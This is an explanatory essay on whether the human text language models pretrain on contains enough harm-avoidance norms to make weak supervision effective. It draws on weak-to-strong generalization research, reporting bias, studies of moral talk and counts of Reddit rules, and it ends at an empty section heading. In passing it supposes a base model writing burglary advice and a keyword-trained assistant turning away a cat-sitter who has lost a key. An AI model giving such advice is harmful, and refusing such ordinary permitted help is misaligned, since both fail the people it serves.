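# Are harm-avoidance norms abundant in the text that language models learn from?

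## Weak supervision, salience and three meanings of harmlessness

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from an enormous amount of human writing. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, hope that a little further training, even of poor quality, can then bring out good behaviour because the writing already describes it. How far this applies to avoiding harm depends on what the writing contains about harm and whether a model can use it, and people disagree about both.

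### Base models and assistants

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model over a pretraining corpus, mostly filtered web pages, and adjust its internal settings to make the actual next token more probable. No one has to label the text as good or bad, true or false. The result is a base model, which only continues text in a plausible way. It will complete a half-written recipe, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper.

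Turning a base model into an assistant takes a second round of training. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are good replies that people have written to sample requests. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, a separate model (the reward model) learns to predict those marks, and the assistant is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The demonstrations and preference judgements are tiny in quantity compared with a pretraining corpus, but collecting them costs money. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the Llama 2 chat models used nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgements. In this second round, the model learns to play one particular speaker, who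 answers requests from anybody and occasionally declines one.

### A small model teaching a large one

RLHF works only as well as people can judge replies. Someone who cannot follow a million lines of code cannot mark it as safe or dangerous to run. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a version of this problem that they could test straight away. They let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the future system. Each task took three training runs:

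1. They finetuned a small base model (that is, trained it further) on correct labels for half of the data, then had it label the other half. This weak supervisor makes plenty of mistakes.
2. They finetuned a large base model on those faulty labels. This is the strong student.
3. They finetuned the large base model on correct labels instead, to see how well it could do at best. This is the ceiling.

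Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has made up 12 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling model's accuracy would score 1, even if that accuracy were low.

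The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every setting. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 (a much smaller and older OpenAI model) typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label, raised that to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. On the third task, reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI writes that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

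Weak labels did badly on reward modelling, the task nearest to what assistant training teaches, but this does not show that pretraining gives a model a firmer grasp of grammar, facts and sentiment than of what makes an assistant's reply good, including harmlessness. The ChatGPT comparisons mix together whatever people like in a reply, so the 10% figure does not measure harmlessness alone. Four of the 22 language datasets, on which weak labels did well overall, come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements about justice, duty, virtue and welfare. Readers cannot check how these four fared because Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their plots for confidentiality. The researchers list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling among the things they could not explain.

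### Salience

A student trained on faulty labels can learn the task, or it can learn to predict the supervisor, errors included. When Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, which made copying trivial, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. When they made the errors random, in a simpler set-up, the student had no pattern of errors to copy and became much more accurate than its labels. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the task or the supervisor's answers are easier for the student to learn.

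This is why the paper considers salience, roughly how prominent a concept already is inside the strong model. If the model already has a prominent representation of the concept the supervisor is trying to convey, the labels only need to identify that concept rather than teach it, and imperfect labels may be good enough. The paper tries several proxies for salience but doesn't present any of them as salience itself.

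Prompting takes the least work. The models were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, or five worked examples, and were not finetuned. Small models did poorly, but with five examples the largest came close to their finetuned performance on many tasks. Three of the seven datasets were from ETHICS (duty, justice and virtue), so the results mildly suggest that a large base model can sort moral judgements when prompted, though the figures are averages over all seven.

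Another stand-in is the linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up, without changing the model. If so simple a classifier can tell true from false, or harmful from harmless, the distinction must already be quite plain in the model's activations. With correct labels, probes reached 72% on average across a set of language tasks, against 82% for finetuning with the same labels, which suggests that for most tasks the activations made the concept only partly readable. But when the researchers first finetuned the model on *weak* labels and then fitted a probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%, so training on faulty labels had made the true concept easier to read. Salience can apparently change after pretraining, which matters when interpreting the probes for harm that researchers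 have since fitted to base models.

The attempt most relevant to an argument about norm text was extra training on unlabelled text. The researchers took the ChatGPT comparison data, removed the preference labels, and trained the base model to predict the conversations and both the good and bad replies. This raised the PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the point where the model did best on the correct labels, which they acknowledge is cheating, the PGR reached 30 to 40%, comparable to the other tasks. So training on more text of a certain kind can make it easier to bring out a judgement about that kind of text with weak labels. However, some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, and the model may have picked up good judgement from them.

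They took the idea from an older paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network, without labels, to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews one character at a time. They found that one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this to only 92.9%. Fixing the unit at its positive or negative value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively.

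Forum rules, warnings and professional codes may not make harm salient in the way that a mass of reviews makes sentiment salient. The network's corpus held only reviews, and whether a review is favourable affects many of its words. Norm text is a fraction of a general corpus, where it is mixed with text that breaks the norms. The sentiment effect was also rather narrow. On reviews of businesses, accuracy hardly rose however many labelled examples Radford and colleagues added, which they attribute partly to product reviews containing nothing about hospitality or atmosphere. Similarly, moderators' rules might make spam and insults salient without making dangerous requests to an assistant much more so.

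### A word without a definition

Burns and colleagues did not define salience. They listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open questions, and later work has mostly used the word just as loosely.

Wen and colleagues, for instance, built a method that uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of labels in which the base model can predict each label from the others, on the theory that such a set will express a single concept, and then trains the model on them. To show where this fails, they made up a person who likes only poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, which they attributed to the concept not being salient. Yet a base model surely represents the sun. It lacks a reason to connect "better poem" with the sun, and a few labelled examples would presumably supply one. So the method can fail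 to elicit a concept either because the model represents it weakly or because the task description does not point to it, and these two problems call for different remedies.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods that use either no labels or labels from much easier tasks. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was true, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. When it asked whether a news comment was sexually explicit, nearly all of them produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. The researchers suggest that political leaning and toxicity are the more salient features. That is plausible, and it would be good news for anyone who hopes that base models represent harm prominently. But the argument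 risks being circular, because the evidence that these features are salient is that the methods picked them, which is what salience is supposed to explain. Avoiding this would require a measure of salience that doesn't depend on which features the methods picked.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical model that separates two parts of salience, how strongly a concept stands out in the data and how well it matches the task. Inputs are points in a high-dimensional space, with the same variance in every direction except **v**, where it is larger by λ. This direction represents the dominant concept that pretraining extracts. The task needs a concept **v**\*, and ρ = |**v** · **v**\*| measures how closely the two align, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. They prove that for hard concepts, a student that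 starts from random settings learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough to **v**\* can surpass its supervisor, though the supervisor's bias limits how well it can do. Pretraining can bring the student that close only if the signal along **v** is detectable and **v** aligns well enough with **v**\*.

For harmlessness, λ describes how strongly the corpus marks its dominant concept, and ρ describes whether that concept is the one somebody wants to teach. Counting norm text bears on λ, but a corpus could be rich in rules about harm and still score low on ρ if the behaviour wanted is an assistant's refusal. The model is far simpler than any real network, but Yao and colleagues have evidence from real ones. Across hundreds of pretraining snapshots of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, weak-to-strong generalization was absent early on and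 then set in fairly abruptly, and it correlated with the appearance of linear representations. Since models improve at almost everything during pretraining, this correlation does not show that one causes the other.

### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues point to a weakness in their own analogy, which they call pretraining leakage. Humans wrote GPT-4's corpus, which very probably contains school science questions much like those in one of the test sets, or forum threads that pose the same tasks in different words. The student may therefore have been trained on good answers before it was trained on the weak labels. A superhuman system's most important abilities might come from some other kind of training, appear in no text, and be harder to bring out, so the results could be too optimistic.

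As a partial check, they turned to images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the student used DINO, a network trained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not require leakage, though classifying photographs is very different from judging conduct. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that in methods that use no outside labels, such as the one with the poems, "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior", and the training pipeline as a whole is only semi-supervised.

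For harmlessness, leakage is more the desired effect than a flaw. Norms against burglary or poisoning are ordinary human knowledge, and anyone who thinks that forum rules and safety warnings make a model easier to train is relying on those norms to leak. People disagree about how much a model learns this way and in what form. Leakage cannot supply judgement about harms that nobody has yet described.

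### Recognising harm, knowing the rules, saying no

Calling a language model "harmless" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings.

*Harm recognition* means telling harmful acts, requests or statements from harmless ones. Burns and colleagues use this sense when they list what they would like to elicit from a superhuman model, including whether a given behaviour puts human lives or well-being at risk. That question has a yes-or-no answer, and one can give a model weak labels for it, as one can for sentiment.

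*Knowledge of harm-avoidance norms* is the ability to state and apply the rules people use to try to prevent injury, abuse, danger or loss. It requires more than recognizing harm, since a model might label a request as harmful without being able to identify who should do what about it.

*Refusal in the assistant role* is a behavior in which the model declines a request made to it because fulfilling the request would do harm.

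Suppose a stranger asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. A base model might pass any test of recognition, such as picking out this request as the suspicious one when the other is about mending a bicycle. It might do equally well at reproducing norms. Given the start of a locksmiths' code of conduct, it might write that members must check that the customer lives at the address, and it might continue a list of forum rules with one against advice on breaking in.

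Given only the stranger's question, the same base model will continue the text, as it was trained to do. On the web, a question like this opens a thread. The next post could be a joke, a question about whether the neighbour knows, a moderator's notice closing the discussion, or a cheerful explanation of how to slip a latch. If the explanation is fairly probable, the model will write it fairly often, even though it can recognise the harm. Representing the thread as one about burglary may even make it better at predicting burglars' advice. The prompt lacks a speaker whom the stranger is addressing and who is likely to refuse.

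A model can also refuse requests with very little ability to recognise harm. If developers trained it to decline anything that mentions getting into a neighbour's house, it would turn away a woman who feeds the neighbour's cat and has lost the key.

Of these three meanings, the weak-to-strong experiments mainly concern recognising and judging. Burns and colleagues scored their language models on labels and on preferences between finished replies, and left out the reinforcement learning step in which an assistant learns to write its own replies. The results may also bear on refusal, since a reward model that ranks "I won't help with that" above the trick with the latch can train an assistant to say it, and researchers have since run weak-label experiments on safety. But the reward model can rank a refusal only if one is among the replies it is given, and a base model that seldom writes refusals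 will seldom supply one.

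## The case that harmlessness is scarce in human text

A base model may seldom write refusals because its training text contains very little that would teach it to be harmless. On this scarcity view, human text is rich in facts and opinions but poor in the harmlessness developers want from an assistant, so weak labels have little to elicit. The two closest published claims are both weaker than this view, and the strongest version of it relies on research into other questions.

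### Two claims that come close

In a footnote to an April 2024 forum post, Andy Arditi and his collaborators assumed, without testing it, that refusal is "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, quote this as a common assumption and then report base models that refuse some harmful requests. The published paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, makes a weaker claim, that finetuning for instruction-following and safety results in models that obey benign requests and refuse harmful ones. That leaves open what pretraining contributed. Neither statement describes the corpus, which could be full of reasons not to help a burglar and still yield a model that refuses only after someone trains it to.

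The other claim comes from a long survey of open problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which has a section titled "Pretraining Produces Misaligned Models". The survey counts a system as aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends. By that definition, a base model that continues a thread of burglary tips is misaligned, even if it represents the norms against burglary well. The survey also says the main cause is widely believed to be undesirable text in the training data, which doesn't imply that text expressing harm-avoidance norms is scarce.

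Some findings in the survey could support the scarcity view. One comparison of base and finetuned models found that finetuning changed the predictions for only a very small fraction of tokens, including those in safety disclaimers and conversational style. Other researchers undid safety training with a little further finetuning on adversarial examples, although large models otherwise resist forgetting what they learned in pretraining. These results may mean that pretraining does little to support harmlessness and that developers add only a thin layer of it afterwards. But the adversarial finetuning removed the habit of refusing, and a model could lose that habit and still recognise harm as well as before. The small change in token predictions also fits the opposite view, that pretraining had already supplied most of what an assistant needs.

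### What everyone expects goes unsaid

The scarcity view has better support in reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it using counts of short phrases from about a trillion words of web text. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. If these counts matched reality, people would be late about fifteen times as often as they are on time. "Murdered" was more than four times as common as "hugged". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, though the United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and 101,474 motorcycle crashes.

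Part of their explanation is the maxim of quantity, a principle of conversation proposed by the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what the listener already knows or can infer. Nobody describes "the man with two legs". The argument for scarcity applies this to conduct:

1. People leave out what they expect others to take for granted.
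2. Most harm avoidance is of this kind. A visitor who does not steal the silver has done nothing worth reporting.
3. Text therefore records much less harm avoidance than there is in life.
4. A model that learns only from text gets a correspondingly weak impression of it.

The first three steps are plausible, at least for ordinary restraint. But the same counts show that harm is over-reported, so a model reads about plenty of murders and crashes from which it could learn to recognize harm. Gordon and Van Durme also propose that people are more likely to mention something the more they value it, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire will give the number of people killed or injured, but probably not the number of chipmunks. They add that the bias varies by genre. In lists of rules, people write down what most readers already accept, because a few do not, and forums and workplaces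 produce many such lists.

The fourth step is weaker still, because readers can infer expectations that a text doesn't state. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences in which an expectation fails. From "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt," a reader can infer that people in crashes often are hurt. In the same way, a tenant's complaint that the landlord "hadn't even fixed the smoke alarm" reveals an unstated norm about landlords. Speakers also presuppose beliefs that they expect listeners to share. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and "I forgot to lock the medicine cabinet" presupposes that somebody ought to lock it.

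Tests of how well language models pick up such traces have so far covered physical facts and everyday events, not norms. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) confirmed the bias for colour: in large corpora, writers mention a colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that pretrained models judged common but unspoken actions and properties better than their corpora did, but overestimated very rare ones, which made the existing bias worse. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. The results suggested that very large models can overcome the kind of bias that comes from words occurring near each other. Today's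 models are far more capable than any of these, so the older failures are poor evidence about them.

Still, scale may not correct every kind of reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reviews research in which language models overcame the bias only to some extent, and notes that people can acquire it too. For example, blind people's beliefs about animal colours match the inadequate information in what sighted people say. If people learn not to hurt each other partly by being scolded, comforted and hit back, a model that learns only from their writing could have similar gaps. None of these studies measured whether it does.

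### How often people talk about right and wrong

People may seldom state a norm even when they could. A team of psychologists tested this in three studies of moral talk in the United States, published in 2023.

They first asked 581 people, recruited online, how much of their daily conversation touched on morality. Participants in one sample estimated about 25% when asked directly. When the same people rated morality alongside topics such as food, money and sport, their estimate fell to 17.9%, not far below the 22.7% for food. The average of four such estimates was 21.5%.

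In the second study, 542 people used a phone app that recorded brief snippets of sound at intervals through the day. They came from four existing research samples: healthy adults before and after a meditation course, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and older adults. At least three trained assistants read each of the 50,961 transcribed snippets and looked for five kinds of moral concern: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. They found these in 3.9% of the snippets. Including general moral words, such as "wrong" or "ought", raised the total to 4.7%.

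The third study covered 111,886 private Facebook posts. The psychologists trained a language model on nearly 7,000 hand-labelled posts and used it to classify the rest. The model found moral content in 2.2% of posts. Fairness and cheating accounted for 47.5% of that content, and care and harm for 31.4%, so only about 0.7% of all posts concerned care or harm.

If web pages resembled Facebook posts, fewer than one in a hundred would touch on the part of morality closest to harmlessness. The psychologists also suggest that people in cultures with strict norms may talk only about violations and unusually demanding good deeds, because good behaviour is expected. That pattern would be consistent with reporting bias.

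The gap between 21.5% and 4.7% is less dramatic than it looks, because participants estimated the share of conversations that touch on morality, while the assistants judged brief snippets. An hour's talk about a divorce might include three minutes on who behaved badly, and a recorder that samples a few moments will probably miss them. The Facebook labelling was less reliable. Human annotators' agreement on whether a post concerned morality at all was 0.59, and the researchers regard values over 0.6 as adequate. But neither problem seems large enough to turn 2% into 20%.

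The scarcity view depends more on whether the measurements carry over to a pretraining corpus, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Friends chatting or posting to each other can leave much unsaid because they already share it. People who write websites have more reason to spell things out, since their readers are strangers and some may take legal action. A corpus also contains laws, manuals and codes of conduct, which people rarely recite in everyday conversation.

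Moral content is also a different category from text that states norms about harm. "Keep bleach away from children" is a harm-avoidance norm, but an annotator looking for moral sentiment could reasonably pass over it as household advice. Safety warnings, medical cautions and much etiquette could be passed over in the same way. A post accusing a politician of disloyalty counts as moral but has little to do with preventing injury. The studies therefore cannot show how much harm-avoidance text there is, even on Facebook.

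Even a small share of a very large corpus is a lot of text. If 0.7% of a ten-trillion-token corpus concerned care or harm, that would be 70 billion tokens. Whether that is enough depends on whether a pattern only has to be detectable or also has to stand out from the rest of the text. A larger corpus makes a faint pattern easier to detect but doesn't make it stand out more, and Yao and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that standing out matters.

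### Restraint that leaves no words behind

The most serious argument for scarcity concerns the training signal. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Anything that helps the model predict the text lowers the penalty.

Knowledge and skill help a language model predict nearly every informative sentence, at least a little. A model that has learned when a treaty was signed can predict the date in a history book, and one that can do arithmetic can predict the total at the bottom of an invoice.

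Much of the harm avoidance in human writing may consist of omissions, and the training signal cannot reward a model for identifying an author's motive when that motive left the words unchanged. Suppose two chemists each write a chapter on pesticides. One knows how to turn a certain compound into a nerve agent and deliberately leaves the method out, while the other has never heard of it. If the two chapters are word for word the same, the penalty for every token is also the same, and the model's predictions don't improve if it works out which author was being careful. The same is true when a writer decides against an insult or a journalist keeps an address out of a story.

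This argument is stronger than the one from reporting bias, because an expectation left unstated in one sentence may be stated in another, while an omission that nobody mentions leaves no trace in the text. It also fits harmlessness in an assistant fairly well, since developers partly want the assistant to leave things out.

The absence of harmful content from text does affect a model, but it need not teach the model that the content is harmful. Probabilities must sum to one, so each time a recipe continues with salt or flour, training lowers the probability of other continuations, including bleach. After enough recipes, the model will almost never suggest bleach, but it will almost never suggest gravel either. It can learn what recipes contain without representing bleach as dangerous. To learn a concept of harm, it needs text in which the danger comes up, such as a warning on a bottle or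 a report of a poisoning.

The argument from omission is limited because people do write about holding back. Novelists describe characters who decide not to pull the trigger, editors explain why they withheld a name, and posters say that they won't give details because somebody could get hurt. A model trained on these passages must predict words that describe the restraint and often the reason for it. So the argument shows that pretraining teaches little from silent restraint, but not how much of human restraint is silent. Counting the omissions directly would be close to impossible.

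The comparison with truth also somewhat overstates how much training favors truth. Web text contains many errors, and training rewards a model for predicting those too. In Gordon and Van Durme's paper, a program that extracts general claims from text found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of the 126 may have come from sentences denying the claim. A base model has to represent what people say about a subject, and truth is useful to it only so far as it helps predict what they say. The same is true of harm, since whether a product injured somebody affects the words of a review, a lawsuit and an apology.

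### A predictor learns the abuse as well

Even if text expressing harm-avoidance norms were plentiful, a defender of the scarcity view could answer that it comes mixed with text that violates them. Anwar and colleagues write that a pretrained model can show strong stereotypical biases, leak private information and provide information on illegal and harmful activities, because undesirable content is so common online. Learning to predict both an abusive thread and the moderator who closes it does not train a model to act like the moderator rather than the abusers.

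Anwar and colleagues explain why filtering abuse out of training data only partly works. Whether a passage is harmful often depends on context, which simple rules and narrow classifiers miss. Filters also remove a disproportionate amount of text from and about marginalised groups. And developers have to keep some terrible material, because a model can't learn history without text about slavery and genocide.

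This convincingly explains why base models misbehave, but it is much weaker evidence that they lack a concept of harmlessness, and may even suggest that they have one. A learner needs contrast to pick out a concept. If every Amazon review had been favourable, a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable would have done little to help Radford and colleagues' network predict the text. Similarly, when a corpus contains threats and apologies, scams and warnings about scams, telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next, because the two kinds of text continue differently. Removing all the harmful text could blur the distinction, a possibility that researchers have since tested by training models on toxic data.

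Anwar and colleagues describe a method that depends on such contrast. Instead of discarding harmful text, the developer puts a marker meaning roughly "good" or "bad" before each sentence of the pretraining data, based on an estimate of what people would prefer. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence, and whoever uses it later puts the "good" marker before the prompt. Researchers who compared this method with several alternatives found it an effective way to let a model learn from harmful text without producing it, but they tested it only on narrow targets, such as toxicity and the formatting of Python code. In later experiments with Google's PaLM 2, marking only a fraction of the documents drastically reduced toxicity.

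The markers came from outside the text, so these experiments don't show that a model would sort an unmarked corpus into the same two groups. Ordinary web pages have cruder markers, such as a moderator's warning, a deleted post or a furious reply. How well these could help a model separate the two groups depends on how many there are and how consistently they accompany harmful text.

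## The case that harm-avoidance norms are everywhere in human text

Anyone who runs a forum, sells drain cleaner or licenses engineers has to deal with strangers, some of whom will hurt people unless told not to. So they publish rules that friends may seldom state to each other, such as a ban on threats, and they often write about it when someone breaks one. According to the abundance argument, the web contains so much such text that a base model can hardly avoid learning what people count as harm and what they expect each other to do about it.

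Language models can learn to tell harmful acts from harmless ones even if harm is not a common subject in human writing overall. It is enough to have a large amount of text in certain genres whose wording depends on harm closely enough that making this distinction helps a model predict the text.

### Four ways for text to mark harm

| Signal | Invented example | What helps a model predict it |
|---|---|---|
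| A stated rule | "Don't post anyone's home address." | Knowing what such places usually forbid |
| A violation followed by a sanction | Someone posts a stranger's address, and a moderator deletes the post and bans the user for a week. | Recognising that the post puts the stranger at risk |
| A dilemma followed by a verdict | A mother asks whether she should have read her son's diary, and a columnist answers that she shouldn't. | Weighing the reasons for the act against the damage |
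| An act followed by its warned-of consequence | "Never run this generator indoors. The fumes can kill you in minutes." | Knowing how injuries happen |

A model can predict a stated rule without much understanding. It can learn from other lists of rules that "no harassment" is likely to follow "no spam" and "no reposts", without being able to recognise harassment. But sanctions, verdicts and warnings depend on the particular act, so predicting them takes some judgement about that act.

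### What forum rules forbid

Researchers have counted forum rules more thoroughly than most norm text, thanks to Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and often post its rules in a sidebar. A typical list might include "Be civil", "No personal information", "Tag your posts" and a ban on advertising. The harms it covers are mostly things members do to each other, such as insults, threats, hate speech and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). To predict the list well, a model has to represent the kind of community and what tends to go wrong there. To predict a detailed rule, such as one forbidding workplaces and number plates as well as names, it also helps to know what would let a stranger track someone down.

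Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, randomly sampled 1,000 subreddits from a set of 10,000 fairly popular ones and labeled their rules by hand, allowing several labels per rule. They found 3,789 rules across 523 of the subreddits and report an average of 7.11 rules per subreddit that had any.

| Type of rule | Rules (of 3,789) | Subreddits with such a rule (of 523) |
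|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 157 (4.1%) | 127 (24.3%) |
| Hate speech | 122 (3.2%) | 105 (20.1%) |
| Personal information | 109 (2.9%) | 82 (15.7%) |
| Format | 529 (14.0%) | 237 (45.3%) |
| Off-topic posts | 274 (7.2%) | 205 (39.2%) |
| Spam | 146 (3.9%) | 123 (23.5%) |

At most 388 rules, about a tenth of the total, concern harassment, hate speech or personal information. Up to a quarter concern format, off-topic posts or spam. Another 244 rules, such as "be civil", concern what the researchers call personality, and 40% of the subreddits with rules had one of these.

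Fiesler and colleagues then trained classifiers on the hand-sorted data and ran them on 100,000 subreddits. The classifiers found rules in 23,752, about a quarter, probably because this larger set included many little-used subreddits. Of those 23,752, only 2.7% had harassment rules, 1.6% had hate speech rules and 0.5% had rules about personal information. These three percentages are probably too low, because the classifiers seem to have missed rare types of rule and over-reported common ones. They found spam rules in under 2% of subreddits, against 24% in the hand-sorted sample, and rules about enforcement in 90%, against 56%, which looks more like classifier error than a real difference between the samples.

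Harm-related rules look more common in a larger study. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities, which together produced about two-thirds of Reddit's activity from April 2018 to December 2023. They sorted the rules with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. At any given time, 72% of the communities had a rule in the category "Respect for Others", which covers hate speech, harassment, antagonism and encouragement to be respectful. By comparison, 75% had a rule about spam or low-quality posts, and 44% had one about format. The category is broader than any of Fiesler and colleagues' labels, and the communities are busier and more recent, so the difference between 24% and 72% doesn't mean that harassment rules tripled.

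The two studies differ much less when we compare rules rather than communities. "Respect for Others" covers 10,782 of Leibmann and colleagues' unique rules, or 16%. In Fiesler and colleagues' sample, rules on personality, harassment, hate speech and personal information add up to at most 17%. A third team, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), tracked the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*. Rules about harassment and civility, hate speech and doxxing make up about 19% of all rules in their monthly counts. That figure is rough, because a language model also labelled these rules and agreed with the majority of human coders only 67% of the time. Still, three teams using different samples and categories found that about one rule in six, or slightly more, concerns how people treat each other.

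The amount of such text has probably grown. Among subreddits whose rules first appear in the archive in 2011–2013, between 37% and 51% started with very few rules. Later subreddits increasingly started with rules about civility or content, and existing ones added rules more often than they dropped them. Rules about harassment and civility were among the least revised, which suggests that moderators easily agree on them.

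Most forum rules are about keeping the forum organized, and this matters more for the abundance argument than the raw totals. A language model could predict rule lists well by representing what moderators forbid, a concept that covers both missing tags and death threats. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical model, forum rules might make that concept stand out without aligning it very well with harmlessness.

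However, the wording of the rules varies a good deal. Only 3% of the rules in Fiesler and colleagues' hand-sorted sample appeared word for word on more than one subreddit, as did 5.3% of those in a larger automated extraction. A model trained on thousands of versions of "don't publish people's private details" can't predict the next one from memory alone, and it predicts better if it represents what the versions have in common.

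Communities also adopt rules when nothing has gone wrong. In *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 people who lead subreddits, fan wikis and servers on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. These leaders adopted rules to solve problems, but also to make their community look legitimate to outsiders or to set it apart from similar ones. The motive makes no difference if a model only has to predict the list of rules. But a rule adopted for appearances may never be followed by a violation and a sanction, so the model's training text may not show what the rule means in practice.

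### Terms of service, professional codes and etiquette

Most commercial websites have terms of service, which usually list things that users mustn't do. Reddit's content policy, as Fiesler and colleagues summarise it, bans content that is illegal, incites violence, threatens or bullies people, reveals confidential information, impersonates someone deceptively, or is spam. Most of that list concerns harm, and it includes things that people running a gardening forum might not think to forbid.

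Other parts of the genre, such as clauses on liability, payment and jurisdiction, have little to do with harm. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how well AI systems apply moderation policies to images and text, draws on the public rules of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. It had to leave out appeals procedures, account penalties and legal boilerplate before breaking the remaining statements into single rules with their qualifiers and exceptions. The exceptions may be the most instructive part. Suppose a policy bans pictures of injuries except in news reports. A news photograph and a post in which an attacker boasts may show the same wound, so a model with some idea of why the ban exists can better predict where the exception falls.

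Privacy policies show why a genre's size is a poor measure of how many harm-avoidance norms it contains. For *Privacy at Scale*, Srinath, Wilson and Giles (2020) searched the May 2019 archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose monthly web crawls are used in many pretraining corpora, for web addresses that mentioned privacy or data protection. After filtering the results, they had a collection, PrivaSeer, of 1,005,781 English policies from 995,487 domains. At about 1,410 words each, that is some 1.4 billion words. These documents exist partly to protect people from exposure and fraud, but most of the text describes what a company does rather than how anyone should behave. When the researchers sorted the paragraphs by vocabulary, four of the seven themes that emerged were about data collection by the company or by third parties. The rest concerned security and contact details, changes to the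 policy, and European readers. Some of the policies also share whole passages in which only the company's name differs, and a model can predict those by recalling the template.

Professional codes deal with harm more directly, and with more serious kinds of it. A doctor's code usually requires consent before treatment, and confidentiality except where someone is in grave danger. A pharmacist's code requires checks on doses and drug interactions. The first canon of the US National Society of Professional Engineers' code is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Some codes also cover when to turn a client away. These rules are meant to prevent harms such as overdoses, collapsed bridges and betrayed confidences, and a passage typically specifies who owes what to whom, and under which conditions. To continue "A pharmacist who notices a dangerous interaction must",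 a model has to account for what the danger is, who can remove it (usually the prescriber), and the need to remove it before the patient gets the drugs.

Librarians' codes complicate the case. Under the American Library Association's code, members are supposed to resist censorship and keep private what people read and look up, so a librarian can wrong a reader by withholding information or by reporting what the reader wanted. A model that learned from these codes would learn, correctly, that declining to help can itself be harmful. That is not usually what people have in mind when they hope that norm text will make a model harmless.

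There are far fewer professional codes than forum rules, since a profession needs only one or two per country. But related writing, such as textbooks, exam questions, training courses and reports of disciplinary hearings, repeats their content many times.

Etiquette guides deal with smaller harms. Reddit's users have written their own, Reddiquette, whose 56 guidelines ask people, among other things, to remember the human and not to get others to troll for them. Traditional guides cover thank-you letters, funerals and dinner parties, and usually try to prevent embarrassment, exclusion or offence. Predicting their advice requires a sense of how another person will feel. But a lot of it isn't about harm. A guide that tells hosts to ask about allergies, which may prevent a death, may also explain where to put the fish knife.

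### What happens to people who break the rules

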